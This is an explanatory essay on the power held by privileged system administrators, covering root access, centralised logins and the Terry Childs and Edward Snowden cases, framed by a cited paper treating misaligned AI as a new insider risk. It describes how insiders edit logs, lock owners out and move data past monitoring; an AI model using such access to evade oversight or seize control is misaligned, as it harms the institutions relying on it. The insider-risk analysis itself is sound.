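# Privileged system administrators as holders of concentrated power over critical systems

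## What can a system administrator do that nobody else can?

A system administrator configures, maintains and repairs computers or networks that others use. Hospitals, banks, city governments and armies all employ them. The work requires privileged access, which is permission beyond that of ordinary users to change how a system works and who may use it. The glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines a privileged user as someone authorized "and therefore, trusted" to do security work that ordinary users may not do.

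Privileged access can let even fairly junior staff do things that their superiors cannot. In 2008 the network engineer Terry Childs locked the city of San Francisco out of administering its own network. In 2012 and 2013 Edward Snowden, a contractor at the US National Security Agency, copied about 1.5 million documents, according to the Department of Defense Inspector General. *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (Pistillo, Stix et al., 2026) lists both men as past insiders, people who harm an organisation through access it gave them. If machines come to do much of the work of soldiers and police officers, rulers may have to worry about whoever has privileged access to those machines, as earlier rulers worried about their guards.

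### Accounts, permissions and root

A computer that serves many people keeps a list of accounts, each with a name, a number and usually a password. Once a person has logged in, the computer attaches their account number to everything they do. Unix, the operating system that Dennis Ritchie and Ken Thompson began at Bell Laboratories around 1970, set a pattern that Linux still follows. Ritchie and Thompson explain in *The UNIX Time-Sharing System* that the system marks every new file with its owner's number and nine permission bits, which are on-off switches. Three bits control whether the owner may read, change or run the file, three do the same for the owner's group, and three apply to everybody else.

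Suppose Anna in the payroll office creates a file of salaries. She lets herself read and change it, lets the payroll group read it, and gives everybody else no access. When Ben from the canteen tries to open the file, the operating system checks whether his user ID matches Anna's, then whether he belongs to the payroll group. Neither is true, so it applies the permissions for everybody else, and Ben gets an error message.

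One account, which Ritchie and Thompson called the super-user and which is now usually called root, skips this procedure. According to *capabilities(7)*, a page of the Linux manual, root has the user number 0 and its programs "bypass all kernel permission checks" (the kernel is the core of the operating system). Anna therefore has no setting that would keep root out of her file, because the system never makes the comparison that stopped Ben. Windows has a close equivalent in its Administrators group, whose members have "complete and unrestricted access to the computer", according to Microsoft's documentation.

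Ritchie (1977), one of Unix's designers, acknowledged this problem in *On the Security of UNIX*, calling the notion of a super-user "a theoretical, and usually practical, blemish on any protection scheme". Linux has since reduced the problem a little. CS50's *capabilities*, a copy of the same manual page for students, explains that Linux has divided root's privileges into separate units since version 2.2. An administrator can therefore give a program one unit without the rest, though somebody still has to grant it.

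It is hard to see how an institution could do without such a person. Ritchie and Thompson made the exemption for backups, because a program that copies a whole disk must read every file on it, including files whose owners have shut everyone else out. Repairs raise the same difficulty. New employees also need accounts, people who leave must lose theirs, and if Anna falls ill the day before payday, someone has to open her file to a colleague. Every list of permitted people therefore needs someone who may change it, and that permission is recorded on another list. At the top of this chain is an account that no other account controls. When nobody trustworthy can use that account, the institution faces a lockout, meaning that the rightful owner of a system cannot administer it, even if the system keeps running. Microsoft advises its customers to set up emergency access accounts, since one mistaken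 setting can shut everybody out.

A computer gives root access to anyone with the right password or digital key and cannot otherwise check who is typing. In a message to the Unix Heritage Society's mailing list, rob (2021) recalls an early phone call to the machine room from a man who said he was Ken, asked for the root password, and got it. rob adds that any competent administrator would have known that Ken Thompson was never awake in the mornings.

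### What privileged access allows

The simplest thing an administrator can do is refuse access. An administrator can disable the finance director's account, and the director cannot log in despite outranking the administrator. The director can complain, but somebody with privileged access has to restore the account.

Copying data is less noticeable than removing it because the originals stay in place. According to Microsoft's documentation, members of the Windows group Backup Operators can back up and restore every file on a computer, whatever permissions protect it. A hospital technician in that group could take home a copy of all the patient records without having had permission to open any of them.

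An administrator can also change or delete data. Changing one digit in a supplier's bank account number can send the next payment elsewhere, and a person who runs both the live database and its backups can destroy both. Being able to change the programs that handle data gives an administrator even more power. Ritchie pointed out that even a careful user who encrypts secret files is "implicitly trusting the system administrator" not to install a doctored encryption program that writes every typed password to a file. Encryption protects data from an administrator only if the user encrypts it on a machine that the administrator does not run.

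An administrator can also act under another user's name. On Unix, a running program can change its real user number only through a privileged operation, which root may invoke. Root can therefore start a program as Anna without knowing her password, and the files it creates will carry her number. An administrator could approve an invoice this way, and an auditor would find Anna's approval on it. Root can also change Anna's password. According to a lecture note from the University of Pisa, modern systems keep encrypted passwords in a file that only root can read. Because of the encryption, root cannot simply read Anna's password there, but it can replace it with a new one. This method is cruder, since Anna's old password stops working and she may ask why.

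Last, an administrator can often edit the logs, which are files that list who did what and when. A US government security standard, reproduced in CSF Tools' *03.01.07*, requires organisations to log privileged functions such as creating accounts, installing patches and changing configuration settings. However, root can edit a log stored on the same machine, just as it can edit other files there. In 1977, Ritchie described how an intruder might exploit a flaw in an old mail program to become super-user, then log in and "clean up the incriminating evidence". On Windows, the Administrators group has the right to manage the security log by default. The usual safeguard is to send a copy of the log immediately to a separate machine, which helps as long as somebody else runs that machine.

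### The chain of control

The administrator described so far controls one computer. Institutions have thousands, and few could keep a separate account list on each, so they centralise logins. *Kerberos* (Steiner, Neuman and Schiller, 1988) describes such a system, built by the Massachusetts Institute of Technology for its campus network, and its design shows where centralised logins concentrate power.

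The central login server holds a secret key for every user and every service, and each user's key comes from their password. When Anna types her name, the server sends her workstation a ticket and a temporary key, both locked with her key. The workstation can unlock them only if she types the right password, which never has to cross the network. She then exchanges this ticket for others, one for each service she wants to use. A ticket for the file server contains her name and is locked with the file server's key. The file server unlocks it, reads her name, checks that the request comes from her, and lets her in.

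The file server never receives Anna's password. It relies on the login server to identify her, as does every other service on the network. Steiner and colleagues note that because the login server has all the keys, it can create messages that convince one party of another's identity. Anyone who controls the login server can therefore do the same. That person could make a valid ticket in the name of the university's president, and the file server could not tell it from a real one.

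In Windows networks, the central login service is called Active Directory, and a group of machines that share one directory is called a domain. According to Microsoft's documentation, members of the Domain Admins group are by default administrators on every computer that joins the domain, and they can change the membership of every other administrative group. This lets them grant or revoke other administrators' privileges.

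Two less obvious jobs carry almost as much power. Backup Operators cannot change the directory's settings, but they can replace files on the login servers, including parts of the operating system, so Microsoft classes them with the administrators of the login service. The people who run the update server have similar power because thousands of machines install whatever it sends, normally with full privileges. One fake update could create a hidden account on all of them overnight. Microsoft's *Design an enterprise access architecture* puts login systems in a "control plane" and tools for deploying and configuring software in a "management plane". An attacker who takes over either plane can often take over the business systems below it without attacking them directly.

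Microsoft's *Success criteria for privileged access strategy* sets out the clean source principle, which holds that whoever controls something that controls a target also controls the target. If Carla controls the update server, and the update server controls the payroll machine, then Carla controls the payroll machine, even if she isn't listed as one of its administrators. Microsoft finds that most large organisations have many thousands of such relationships, some of which loop back on themselves. They can also extend outside the organisation. SpecterOps' *The Clean Source Principle and the Future of Identity Security* (2025) gives the example of a company's program code on the hosting site GitHub. The site shows which users may change the code, but if those users log in through an outside identity service, the code is only as safe as that service.

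### Who can overrule whom: an invented example

An imaginary hospital group has 5,000 machines and 40 administrators. Three of the administrators run the login service, four run the update server and two run the backups. The other 31 each look after about 160 machines in particular buildings. The group updates and backs up its login servers with the same tools as its other machines, which is a common shortcut.

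| Who | How many | Machines they can control | Who can take away their access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chief executive | 1 | None | The login team |
| Building administrators | 31 | About 160 each | The login team |
| Backup staff | 2 | Every server they back up, including the login servers | The login team |
| Update staff | 4 | All 5,000 | The login team |
| Login team | 3 | All 5,000 | Each other, and indirectly the backup and update staff |

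A hostile building administrator can do only limited damage, because someone on the login team can disable the account and colleagues can repair the affected machines, of which there are at most 160. A member of the update staff can do more by sending the login servers a program that adds its sender to the login team's group, which lets that person remove the original three members. A member of the backup staff can gain the same power by restoring an altered system file. Nine people can therefore gain the login team's powers, although the organisation chart puts only three at the top. If the login team updated and backed up its own servers with separate tools, the number would fall to three.

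Any of the three can also remove the other two in about a minute, so whoever acts first in a quarrel has the advantage. Microsoft, describing how it protects its own administrators, recommends having fewer accounts in higher-risk roles. This is sound advice against outside attackers, since every extra account is another password to steal. But it also leaves fewer colleagues who could stop a hostile administrator, or none if only one person holds the role.

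The chief executive can order any of the 40 to do anything lawful, and can dismiss them. But a dismissed login administrator keeps access to the network until someone with the same access removes it. If one of the three login administrators removed the other two, shut out the update and backup staff, and refused to cooperate, the hospital group would have to rebuild its login service and send people to reset the machines by hand. At half an hour per machine, the resets would take 2,500 hours, or nearly eight working days for 40 technicians, assuming the data are intact.

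### Authority, control and three kinds of power

The example depends on the difference between formal authority and technical control, which everyday speech blurs. Formal authority is the right to give orders, and it comes from law, contract or rank. Technical control is the ability to make machines carry out one's commands. NIST's glossary entry *privilege* defines privileges as "the authorized behavior of a subject", defined by an authority and embodied in policy or rules. In a well-run institution, the machines' settings match the written rules, so the difference between authority and control hardly matters. It starts to matter when the settings and the rules diverge. The chief executive has authority over the hospital's computers but no control of them. A dismissed administrator whose account still works has control without authority, as did the man on the telephone who said he was Ken.

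Authority outside computing usually comes with some checks. A police officer needs a warrant to search a house, and an employee who borrows the key to a colleague's cabinet may have to sign for it. Root access has no such checks unless somebody builds them in. One option is two-person control, which requires two authorised people to carry out a sensitive action together. Another is a quorum, which requires a minimum number of key holders from a larger group.

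An administrator with control but without authority has three powers. The first, the power to withhold, is the ability to stop others from using or changing a system by refusing access or help. Examples include disabling accounts, deleting data, and keeping silent about a password nobody else knows. Victims usually notice quickly, and the administrator can still restore access, which makes this power useful for bargaining. The second, the power to disclose, is the ability to copy what a system holds and give it to outsiders. Victims may learn of the disclosure late or never, and it cannot be undone, because changing passwords does not affect copies that outsiders already have.

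The power to command is the ability to make a system carry out one's orders, including orders given in another user's name. Its importance depends on what the system controls. On a payroll server, it can move money. On most office networks, it moves documents and messages, which people still have to act on before anything happens outside the computer. Where machines open doors, steer vehicles or aim weapons, fewer human steps separate an order from its physical effect.

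## How did one engineer lock San Francisco out of its own network?

In July 2008 Terry Childs withheld the passwords to a computer network from its owner, the city of San Francisco, for twelve days. The network kept running, but nobody else could repair it, change its settings or connect anything new to it. The fullest account of the case is *P. v. Childs* (2013), the California Court of Appeal opinion that upheld his conviction.

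Childs joined the city's Department of Telecommunications and Information Services (DTIS) in April 2003 as its principal network engineer. Two years later the department assigned him to build FiberWAN, a fibre-optic network meant to replace the city's older system and link most city departments. He had lobbied to do the work himself instead of leaving it to Cisco, which made the equipment. By 2008 FiberWAN carried about 60 percent of the city government's traffic, according to IT World Canada's *San Francisco Mayor convinces Terry Childs to hand over the network passwords*.

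FiberWAN had five core routers, devices that choose the path data takes, spread over three sites. Each department connected to the core through its own smaller device. If one core router failed, the others took over its traffic, but the department that ran the network did not plan as carefully for the loss of an administrator.

### From shared access to sole access

At first, several people could look after FiberWAN. Childs and his assistant, the senior network engineer Glacier Ybanez, both used the administrative password. The other network engineers could read the configurations, the files that tell each device how to handle data, and a shared server held backup copies.

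By July 2006, Richard Robinson, the department's chief operating officer, had received numerous complaints about outages and believed that undocumented changes to FiberWAN had caused some of them. The network engineers then received a memo telling them to record every change or risk discipline. Childs apparently took it as an attack on his authority, and he threatened to go on stress leave if the department outsourced any of the FiberWAN installations.

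Ybanez spent many months on another assignment, which left Childs alone with the network. When Ybanez came back in March or April 2007, the passwords were different and the backups were no longer on the shared server. Childs later testified that his manager, Herbert Tong, had told him to take FiberWAN off that server so that no unskilled person could modify it. Childs refused to give Ybanez the new password, fearing that Ybanez would pass it to management if pressed. Ybanez said he would, because the passwords did not belong to him. From that spring, only Childs could administer the network.

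Anyone with physical access to a router can usually regain control of it without the password, as St Sauver explained in *Loss of Network Control Incidents* (2008), a talk to university network staff. An engineer plugs a cable into the router's console port, restarts the router and sets a new password. This works well only if the router keeps its configuration in non-volatile memory, which retains its contents without power. A router that keeps its configuration only in volatile memory loses it when restarted.

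In December 2007 a power failure at the city's Human Services Agency revealed that Childs had set up the agency's device this way. When the power returned, the agency could not connect to FiberWAN until he reloaded the configuration. After the agency's information security officer protested, Childs said he wanted to stop anybody from plugging into the device and extracting its settings, and he suggested switching off its password recovery feature instead. The officer and Tong agreed. Childs soon switched the feature off on every city department's device, and none of those devices held a backup. An engineer who forced access to one would find only the factory settings.

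The core routers did not allow Childs to switch the feature off, so he erased the configurations in their non-volatile memory. By March 2008 any restart, whether from a power cut or an engineer's attempt to reset the password, would have wiped a core router and left it offline until Childs loaded a backup by hand.

That month a fire cut the power at two secondary sites, and other core routers had to carry their traffic. Childs had previously asked the department to buy terminal servers for those sites so that engineers could reach the routers' consoles remotely, but it had refused, calling them unnecessary and insecure. After the fire he installed his own, with modems and telephone lines, and protected them with passwords only he knew. He could now dial into the network from home without leaving a record.

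On 8 July 2008, the day before the department removed him, Childs disabled the console ports on all five core routers. The next morning he changed the password and set the routers to accept administrative commands from only one computer, so that even someone with the right password could not administer them from any other machine. He testified that he wanted access from the Hall of Justice, where he was due to work that day.

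### Why his manager did not confront him

Tong learned of the problem in May 2007, when a city department could not reach a state database and Childs was away without his phone or laptop. Tong told Ybanez to fix the fault, and Ybanez replied that he had no administrative access. Tong understood that the network now depended on one man, but he chose to leave the matter alone when Childs returned.

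Tong had several reasons. He was under pressure to finish FiberWAN, which he thought would take another six to nine months. Childs was working hard on it, and Tong feared that he would retaliate by doing less. Tong also expected Childs to let Ybanez back in eventually, and doubted that an engineer so proud of the network would damage it. He believed that if he was wrong about Childs, password recovery would let a new administrator in. Childs removed that option over the following year, beginning with a step that Tong approved.

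When Childs took extended leave, he gave Tong a sealed envelope that he said contained the passwords. When Childs returned, Tong gave it back unopened so that Childs would not suspect anyone of changing the network in his absence.

By February 2008 Tong had changed his mind. Ybanez needed access for a police project, and Tong ordered Childs to provide it. Childs refused, and he also refused to give Tong the passwords. He said that they might be passed on to Tong's manager, that nobody else could run the network, and that he had copyrighted the configurations as his intellectual property. Childs told Ybanez that the configurations would disappear if a manager tried to restart the system, which Ybanez thought was crazy. Tong had told Childs not to run devices from volatile memory but did not know that Childs had set up the whole network that way.

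Tong asked Cisco for help getting into the network and told Robinson they had to decide what to do about Childs, their principal engineer. Robinson already knew that Childs had failed a background check for work on police systems. He then learned that Childs had concealed an adult criminal conviction when the city hired him, which was grounds for dismissal. The department still kept him in charge of FiberWAN for several more months. In May, as layoffs loomed, Childs told a co-worker that managers could not touch him because "I have the keys to the kingdom." He later said he was joking about his skill.

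It is unclear how many others knew that Childs had sole access. According to the court, Robinson discovered this only in June 2008. Computerworld's *Sorting out the facts in the Terry Childs case*, written weeks after the arrest, reported that people throughout the department knew, and that Childs was on call every hour of the year. An anonymous insider quoted second-hand in Linux Journal's *When IT Goes Bad...Or Good...Or Too Good* said that staff and managers had accepted the arrangement.

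The city had also cut about 200 of its 350 IT posts since 2000, mostly by moving them to other divisions, a union official told IT World Canada. The remaining staff may have been glad to have an engineer who answered every call. The city had no good way to notice what he installed. Its chief administrative officer for IT, Ron Vinson, said the department tracked changes manually and relied on whoever made a change to report it, according to Datamation's *Rogue Sys Admin Still Haunts San Francisco*.

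### The meeting of 9 July 2008

The dispute came to a head on Friday 20 June, when Jeana Pieralde, the department's new security manager, arrived at the main data centre to inventory FiberWAN's devices before a move to another building. Nobody had told Childs. He ranted at her and photographed her with his phone until she locked herself in an office and called Robinson. When Tong did not share his concern, Childs told him, "This means war and I am ready." Robinson ordered him to leave the data centre.

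Over the next few weeks, managers consulted the city attorney's office, the human resources department and the police about how to recover the passwords. They decided to reassign Childs and to ask him for the passwords at the meeting where they told him. They invited a union representative, who declined to come after concluding that the department had a right to the information.

On 9 July Childs was at the Hall of Justice, connecting the police department's computers to FiberWAN. In a later court filing he said he walked "unwittingly" into a surprise meeting, according to Computerwoche's *Accused rogue admin Terry Childs makes his case*. He had some warning, though, because a co-worker had just phoned to tell him he was losing the FiberWAN job.

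Robinson and a human resources official were waiting for Childs. A speakerphone connected the room to the data centre, where Tong, other staff and Cisco engineers listened, ready to test any password he gave. Childs first claimed he no longer had administrative access. He then gave passwords that did not work, said the department's managers were not qualified to have the real ones, and denied that any backup configurations existed.

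After 40 to 60 minutes a police inspector, James Ramsey, joined them. He warned Childs that refusing could violate section 502 of the California Penal Code, the state's computer crime law, and pleaded with him to cooperate, but Childs still refused. Robinson put Childs on administrative leave and collected his identification, keys, pager and phone. Childs left with a city-owned laptop in his backpack. It held the access codes and an encrypted disc with a backup of the whole configuration, and he could have used it to reach the network over an internet connection.

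### Twelve days without control

Staff who searched his locked laboratory found two filing cabinets, each secured with a cabinet lock and two padlocks. Somebody had cut a hole in the side of each and run cables through it to a working device inside that could have given an outsider a way into FiberWAN. The staff disconnected the devices but found no configurations.

St Sauver estimated that about 1,100 devices might need resetting, and none could be safely reset without a copy of its settings. An engineer from an IT services company told IT World Canada that rebuilding the network would be like "playing 3D chess", because the city would have to ask people at every site what was connected to what and would still miss something. The department therefore first tried to get in without interrupting service. By 17 July this had failed, and the team began to take greater risks.

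Maintenance at the data centre required a power cut on 19 July, which Childs had known about before his suspension. The department postponed it for fear of losing the router configurations. CIO's *Sorting out the facts in the Terry Childs case* doubted this risk at the time, arguing that the city could not have known what was in the routers' memory without the passwords. But Childs had told Ybanez about the volatile memory in February, and he admitted at his trial that the core routers ran on it.

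More than 65 departments depended on FiberWAN, and none of them lost service between 9 and 21 July. But the department that ran the network could not diagnose faults, change configurations, or replace Childs as administrator, and it had to postpone connecting two more departments. Ordinary users can go a long time without noticing such a lockout, until something breaks.

Meanwhile, Childs drove to Nevada with the laptop and the backups and withdrew almost $10,000 from his bank account, which he said he needed for living costs and a lawyer. Police arrested him at his home in Pittsburg, California, on the night of 12 July. He was jailed on $5 million bail.

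On 21 July Mayor Gavin Newsom visited him there without telling the department. Childs's lawyer said the mayor was the only person Childs felt he could trust. Accounts of the handover differ. Newsom's communications director, who was in the room, said that Childs wrote out the codes and that they "ended up working", according to ABC7 News' *Judge refuses to lower Childs bail*. Newsom later testified that he came away furious and felt used, and NBC Bay Area reported that working codes came only afterwards, through the defence lawyers.

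According to the appeal opinion, Childs supplied the correct passwords and the backups through his lawyer, but the first attempt to log in failed. He then gave further information that let the department log in through one specific device. His rule that the core routers should accept commands from only one computer would explain why correct passwords could fail.

Within days, several engineers had administrative access to FiberWAN, and a backup was on a shared server again. The city paid outside consultants $646,000 and valued its own staff's time at $220,000. An expert testified that rebuilding the configurations from scratch would have cost $300,000. That was less, but it would have meant taking the network down.

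### The case for Childs

Childs testified that he had acted to protect the network because he thought his managers were too lax about security. Some of the expert testimony supported him. Three experts said it was unwise to give an administrative password over a speakerphone. A defence expert added that giving managers administrative access was not good practice, since they generally did not need it.

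Some of the settings that looked sinister also had ordinary uses. CIO pointed out that engineers often disable password recovery on equipment they cannot lock away, and that modems let them deal with emergencies at night. St Sauver nevertheless advised against disabling recovery, and the best argument for his advice is the danger of doing so without backups. Many careful engineers would disable recovery on a router in an unlocked cupboard, but very few would also keep the only copy of its configuration in their own backpack.

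The prosecution then gave the defence an unexpected argument when it opposed a reduction in bail by filing a list found on Childs's computers. CRN's *San Francisco Prosecutor Exposes City Passwords* described the list as 137 group usernames and passwords for the city's virtual private network (VPN), which lets staff connect from outside. Some appeared to belong to the mayor's office and the police. The filing became a public record, and reporters obtained copies.

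The passwords alone were not enough to get into the network, because the VPN also required a second check. But the department had to change them all, which locked out every VPN user until they reconfigured their computers. CIO described the lockout as the city network's first failure since the arrest. A spokeswoman for the district attorney told Preimesberger (2008, *San Francisco Network Passwords Spilled by Prosecutors*) that her office had always meant to use the codes as evidence, and that Childs's conduct had made it necessary to change them.

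The mistake made Childs's complaint about careless officials more believable, but his own record on security was poor. In July 2007, and again in January 2008, he applied to copyright the design of FiberWAN. His filings showed the undisclosed locations of some devices, and anyone could inspect them at the Library of Congress. Childs said he had not known this. His modems also allowed unlogged access to the network he was supposedly securing. According to the court, he did not mention security when he refused to hand over the passwords on 9 July.

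Even the prosecution was unsure of Childs's motive. Lead prosecutor Conrad Del Rosario told the jury that Childs had tried to make himself an "indispensable employee", but after the verdict he told ABC7 News, "I can't say what was in his mind."

### What the jurors made of it

In August 2009, a judge dismissed three charges concerning the modems, leaving one count of disrupting or denying computer services. Jurors convicted Childs of it in April 2010, after a trial of several months. One juror, Jason Chilton, a senior network engineer with the same advanced Cisco certification as Childs, gave a long account the next day in IT World Canada's *Interview with Terry Childs juror*.

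Chilton said the jury easily agreed that the city had lost a service, because administering the routers was itself a service. The jurors spent most of their time on whether Robinson was an "authorized user", a term the judge had not defined for them. The city had no written policy on who could have access. An email from late June persuaded them. In it, Childs had sent Tong the usernames and passwords for some new accounts and copied in Robinson. The jurors asked why Childs had sent Robinson passwords if he thought him unfit to have them.

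Chilton described Tong as weak-willed and thought that years of indulgence had taught Childs to expect no serious consequences. He believed Childs left the meeting expecting that the city would fail to get into the network and would have to ask him back. IT World Canada quoted Chilton as saying that if the city had been on trial, it would probably have been "guilty of a lot of stuff too". Another juror, Amy Heine, agreed that there had been mismanagement but thought Childs had known what he was doing.

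Chilton also believed that Childs could have avoided prison by creating an account for someone else and letting that person remove Childs's account. This would have addressed the objection to the speakerphone, since nobody would have had to read Childs's password aloud.

The judge replaced one juror before the verdict. Juror 12 had written to the judge that the other eleven wanted to convict and that he felt pressured to agree. He also wrote that he would become angry, and might not be impartial, if he did not get a longer lunch break. The judge removed him for revealing the deliberations and for threatening a biased verdict. The jury started again with an alternate and convicted Childs that afternoon. On appeal, Childs argued that the judge had really removed the juror for doubting his guilt. The appeal judges disagreed, finding that the juror's misconduct was clear from the record.

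In August 2010 the judge sentenced Childs to four years in prison, two for the offence and two more because the loss exceeded $200,000. He had already spent two years in jail, as Connolly noted in *Childs Sentenced in SF FiberWAN Case, but Bosses Also Bear Blame* (2010). The following May the court ordered him to pay the city $1,485,791 in restitution.

Childs accepted that he owed $379,861 of this, the cost of trying to regain control between 9 and 21 July. After he gave up the passwords, the city spent the other $1.1 million on a new security system and on checking whether he could still get in, and he disputed that part. The appeal court upheld the full amount, reasoning that the city did not have to wait for a former administrator to break in before protecting itself. About three-quarters of the bill therefore came from the loss of trust in him rather than from the lockout itself.

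### Denying service to an authorized user

Section 502(c)(5) of the Penal Code punishes anyone who knowingly and without permission disrupts computer services or denies them to an authorized user. Childs argued that the legislature had written the law to target hackers, and that he had not broken into anything because the city had given him his access. He also argued that no court had yet convicted an employee for refusing to reveal a password, and that the city should have treated him as an insubordinate employee.

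The California Court of Appeal noted that several offences in section 502 require the offender to gain access to a computer without permission, but the one at issue does not mention access. The judges inferred that the legislature meant it to cover people who abuse lawful access. They found support in the law's history. Section 502 protects employees who act within the scope of their employment, and in 1999 the legislature limited that protection to acts "reasonably necessary" to the employee's work. Legislative reports described the change as closing a loophole for disaffected employees who tampered with company data.

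On the judges' reading, a lockout can be a crime even if the network never goes down, as San Francisco's never did. They found that Childs had denied the city services it had a right to, because it could not appoint a new administrator, remove the old one, change the network, add departments to it or monitor its integrity.

The appeals court did not define "authorized user" because Childs's lawyers had failed to ask for a definition at trial. The case's most detailed answer to what the term meant was therefore the jury's inference from one email. The court published its ruling that the offence can apply to employees, which makes that ruling a precedent in California. It did not publish its discussion of Childs's other arguments.

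Several observers thought the law was too broad. In IT World Canada's *After verdict, debate rages in Terry Childs case*, Gartner analyst John Pescatore called it vague and full of loopholes, and said he had not expected a conviction. Childs's lawyer, Richard Shikman, thought the case had called for "prosecutorial restraint". The timing gives that view some support, because police arrested Childs six days before an administrative hearing that the city had scheduled for 18 July to consider his refusal. Chilton suspected that the trip to Nevada and the cash had turned an employment matter into a criminal one.

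*Terry Childs*, a page of course notes from Loyola University Chicago, also objects that on this reading the law might catch anyone who makes a mistake at work, and almost certainly anyone who stands up for better security. The first worry seems exaggerated. The judge told the jury that Childs had to know that he was denying a service and that the person he denied was an authorized user, so an engineer who crashes a server by accident would not be guilty. The columnist Paul Venezia, quoted by snydeq in *Rough Justice For Terry Childs* on the discussion site Slashdot, asked whether the law should also apply to whoever published the VPN passwords and so caused a lockout. Publishing them was careless, but under the same requirement a prosecutor would have to prove that the person knew it would deny users a service.

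The second worry is harder to dismiss, because an administrator who refuses a reckless order is knowingly denying something to a superior. The appeal judges accepted that the legislature had not meant to make every employee's misuse of a computer a crime, but they stressed that Childs knew, when Robinson asked for the passwords, that he was no longer the network's administrator and that nobody else could get in. Those two facts make the ruling narrower than its critics feared. An administrator who is still in the job and refuses to give a manager a password that a colleague also holds would have a much better defence than Childs.

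## What did Edward Snowden's access allow, and did the NSA reduce such access afterwards?

Unlike Terry Childs, who stopped his employer from running its own network, Edward Snowden left the network he worked on running normally and copied what it held, so his case is about the power to disclose. The network belonged to the US National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications for the government. Most of what the public knows about his methods comes from Snowden himself and from a source hostile to him, the House Intelligence Committee's *Review of the Unauthorized Disclosures of Former National Security Agency Contractor* (2016), which the committee released that December with many passages blacked out.

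### A contractor in the Kunia tunnel

Snowden worked for Dell, which maintained computers for the NSA under contract. At the end of March 2012 he moved to the agency's centre in Hawaii as a field systems administrator. Most of the staff there had recently left for a new building, but technical support stayed at the old site in the Kunia tunnel. Part of his job, according to the House committee, was to move large numbers of files between servers that ran Microsoft SharePoint, a program for sharing documents inside an organisation. According to *Review of Snowden's book Permanent Record* (2019), which is critical of the book, Snowden describes himself in the memoir as the only employee of the Office of Information Sharing.

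General Keith Alexander, then the NSA's director, told Congress in June 2013 that about 1,000 administrators had the same level of authority as Snowden over parts of the network, and The Washington Times (2013) reported that most of them were contractors. Alexander told senators that the government had begun to outsource this kind of work about 14 years earlier (Pellerin, *NSA Director*, 2013). He also said that an administrator could set the auditing conditions on a portion of the network (*The NSA Hearing, by the Numbers*, 2013).

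An accident in June 2012 gives some idea of how much one contractor could disrupt. Snowden installed a patch, a small software update, on a group of servers that supported NSA field sites. The servers crashed, and several sites lost network access. A senior support manager sent the administrators a sarcastic email asking who was responsible. Snowden replied to everyone, copied in an executive several levels up, and accused the manager of finger-pointing. The official who managed his contract reprimanded him the next day, and he apologised the following week. The House committee gives great weight to this quarrel because the mass copying began a few weeks later.

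### How he copied the documents

According to the House Intelligence Committee, none of Snowden's methods required advanced computer skills. He used wget and DownThemAll, two programs that automatically download every file on a list of web addresses. The NSA had both on its classified networks because administrators had legitimate uses for them. Where an internal site numbered its pages, he wrote a short script to generate the addresses for the program to download. He took the documents from the NSA's internal network and from a top-secret network that the intelligence agencies share. The committee dates the first mass download to 12 July 2012, while the Department of Defense Inspector General places the removal between August 2012 and May 2013.

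According to Snowden, much of this was an approved project. He had been reading the bulletin boards where NSA sites posted news and saving whatever interested him. When someone complained that he had exceeded his storage quota, he proposed sharing the collection with his colleagues. His boss agreed to an automated version, which Snowden named Heartbeat. It scanned the networks of the NSA, the CIA, the FBI and the Defense Department for new documents and copied them in full, so that staff in Hawaii would still have them if the cable to headquarters failed. He writes that nearly all the documents he later gave to journalists came to him through Heartbeat.

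These accounts conflict less than their tone suggests. According to the committee, a fellow administrator asked Snowden why his drive was unusually full, and he gave an explanation that fitted his job. Snowden said in 2019 that he "wrote some scrapers", the usual term for programs like wget. Heartbeat and the scraping may have been largely the same thing. The committee's unredacted text never mentions Heartbeat, and the government has blacked out the paragraphs that might settle the matter.

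Snowden found at least one important document through clean-up work. He said in a podcast that he had been searching for files stored at the wrong level of secrecy, as a favour to the team at the next desk. The searches turned up a draft report on STELLARWIND, a warrantless surveillance programme that President George W. Bush had authorised after the attacks of September 2001. Somebody from the NSA inspector general's office had left it on a less secure system. Snowden was supposed to delete it, but he read it first.

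He also went well beyond his duties. The committee found that he used his administrator privileges to search other employees' personal network drives and copy files from them. Some of the drives belonged to people deciding whether to hire him for another job, and he searched those for files on hiring and promotion. He asked several colleagues for their security credentials, which let him see material he could not open with his own. One of these colleagues later lost his security clearance and resigned.

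Snowden used his desktop computer to help get the files out of the building. NSA Hawaii was moving its staff to "thin clients", which are screens and keyboards connected to a virtual computer on a server. In August 2012 Snowden asked for a common intermediate setup, an ordinary computer used only to display the virtual one. He knew the NSA logged what people did on ordinary computers while they were connected to the network. The committee says this setup opened a loophole, but its explanation of how he exploited it is still secret. His large transfers between servers did not trigger an alarm because moving data in bulk was his job.

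In late March 2013 he became an analyst for another contractor, Booz Allen Hamilton, in a unit that defended military networks. The job gave him access to more documents, but his new desk didn't have the kind of machine he needed to take files out, so he had to drive twenty minutes back to his old desk after hours. On 15 May he asked for two weeks' medical leave, and four days later he flew to Hong Kong. His employer started looking for him on 3 June and reported him to NSA security on 5 June, the day the *Guardian* published its first story.

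Lonny Anderson, the NSA's technology chief, said that "the lion's share" of the material was open to Snowden because of his top-secret clearance rather than his privileges as an administrator, according to Techdirt's *NSA Admits Lots Of People Could Have Done What Snowden Did*. Thousands of employees had the same clearance. Intelligence agencies had deliberately widened access to secrets after the 2001 attacks, and 70 percent of the NSA's workforce had joined since then, according to SBS's *Comment*.

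Anderson's point is probably right about reading the documents, but it explains less about removing them. An analyst who suddenly copied hundreds of thousands of files between servers would have had to explain why, whereas Snowden's job gave him both the tools and a routine reason to use them. One official quoted in NPR's *Officials* said, "He wasn't a ghost. He wasn't that clever. He did his job."

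### What remains in dispute

The House committee's 22 members unanimously approved its review, but much of it relied on indirect evidence. To protect any future prosecution, committee staff did not interview Snowden, his co-workers or his supervisors. They instead interviewed officials who had read reports of interviews with the co-workers and supervisors. The review's account of Snowden's conversations at work therefore reached the committee through several intermediaries.

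Its sharpest critic, the journalist Barton Gellman, is not neutral either, since he was one of four journalists who received Snowden's files. In The Century Foundation's *House Intelligence Committee's Terrible, Horrible, Bad Snowden Report*, Gellman disputes the committee's claim that Snowden was a habitual liar. The committee wrote that Snowden left the Army because of shin splints, not broken legs, and that he never earned a high school equivalency diploma. Gellman, who had examined the records, reported a diagnosis of stress fractures in both shins and a diploma dated 2 June 2004. In a footnote to its full review, the committee acknowledges that one of Snowden's associates claims to have seen official records of the diploma, but it also cites a 2006 online post in which Snowden said he had no diploma. Gellman has the better evidence on both points, which is a reason for caution about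 the committee's other judgements of Snowden's character.

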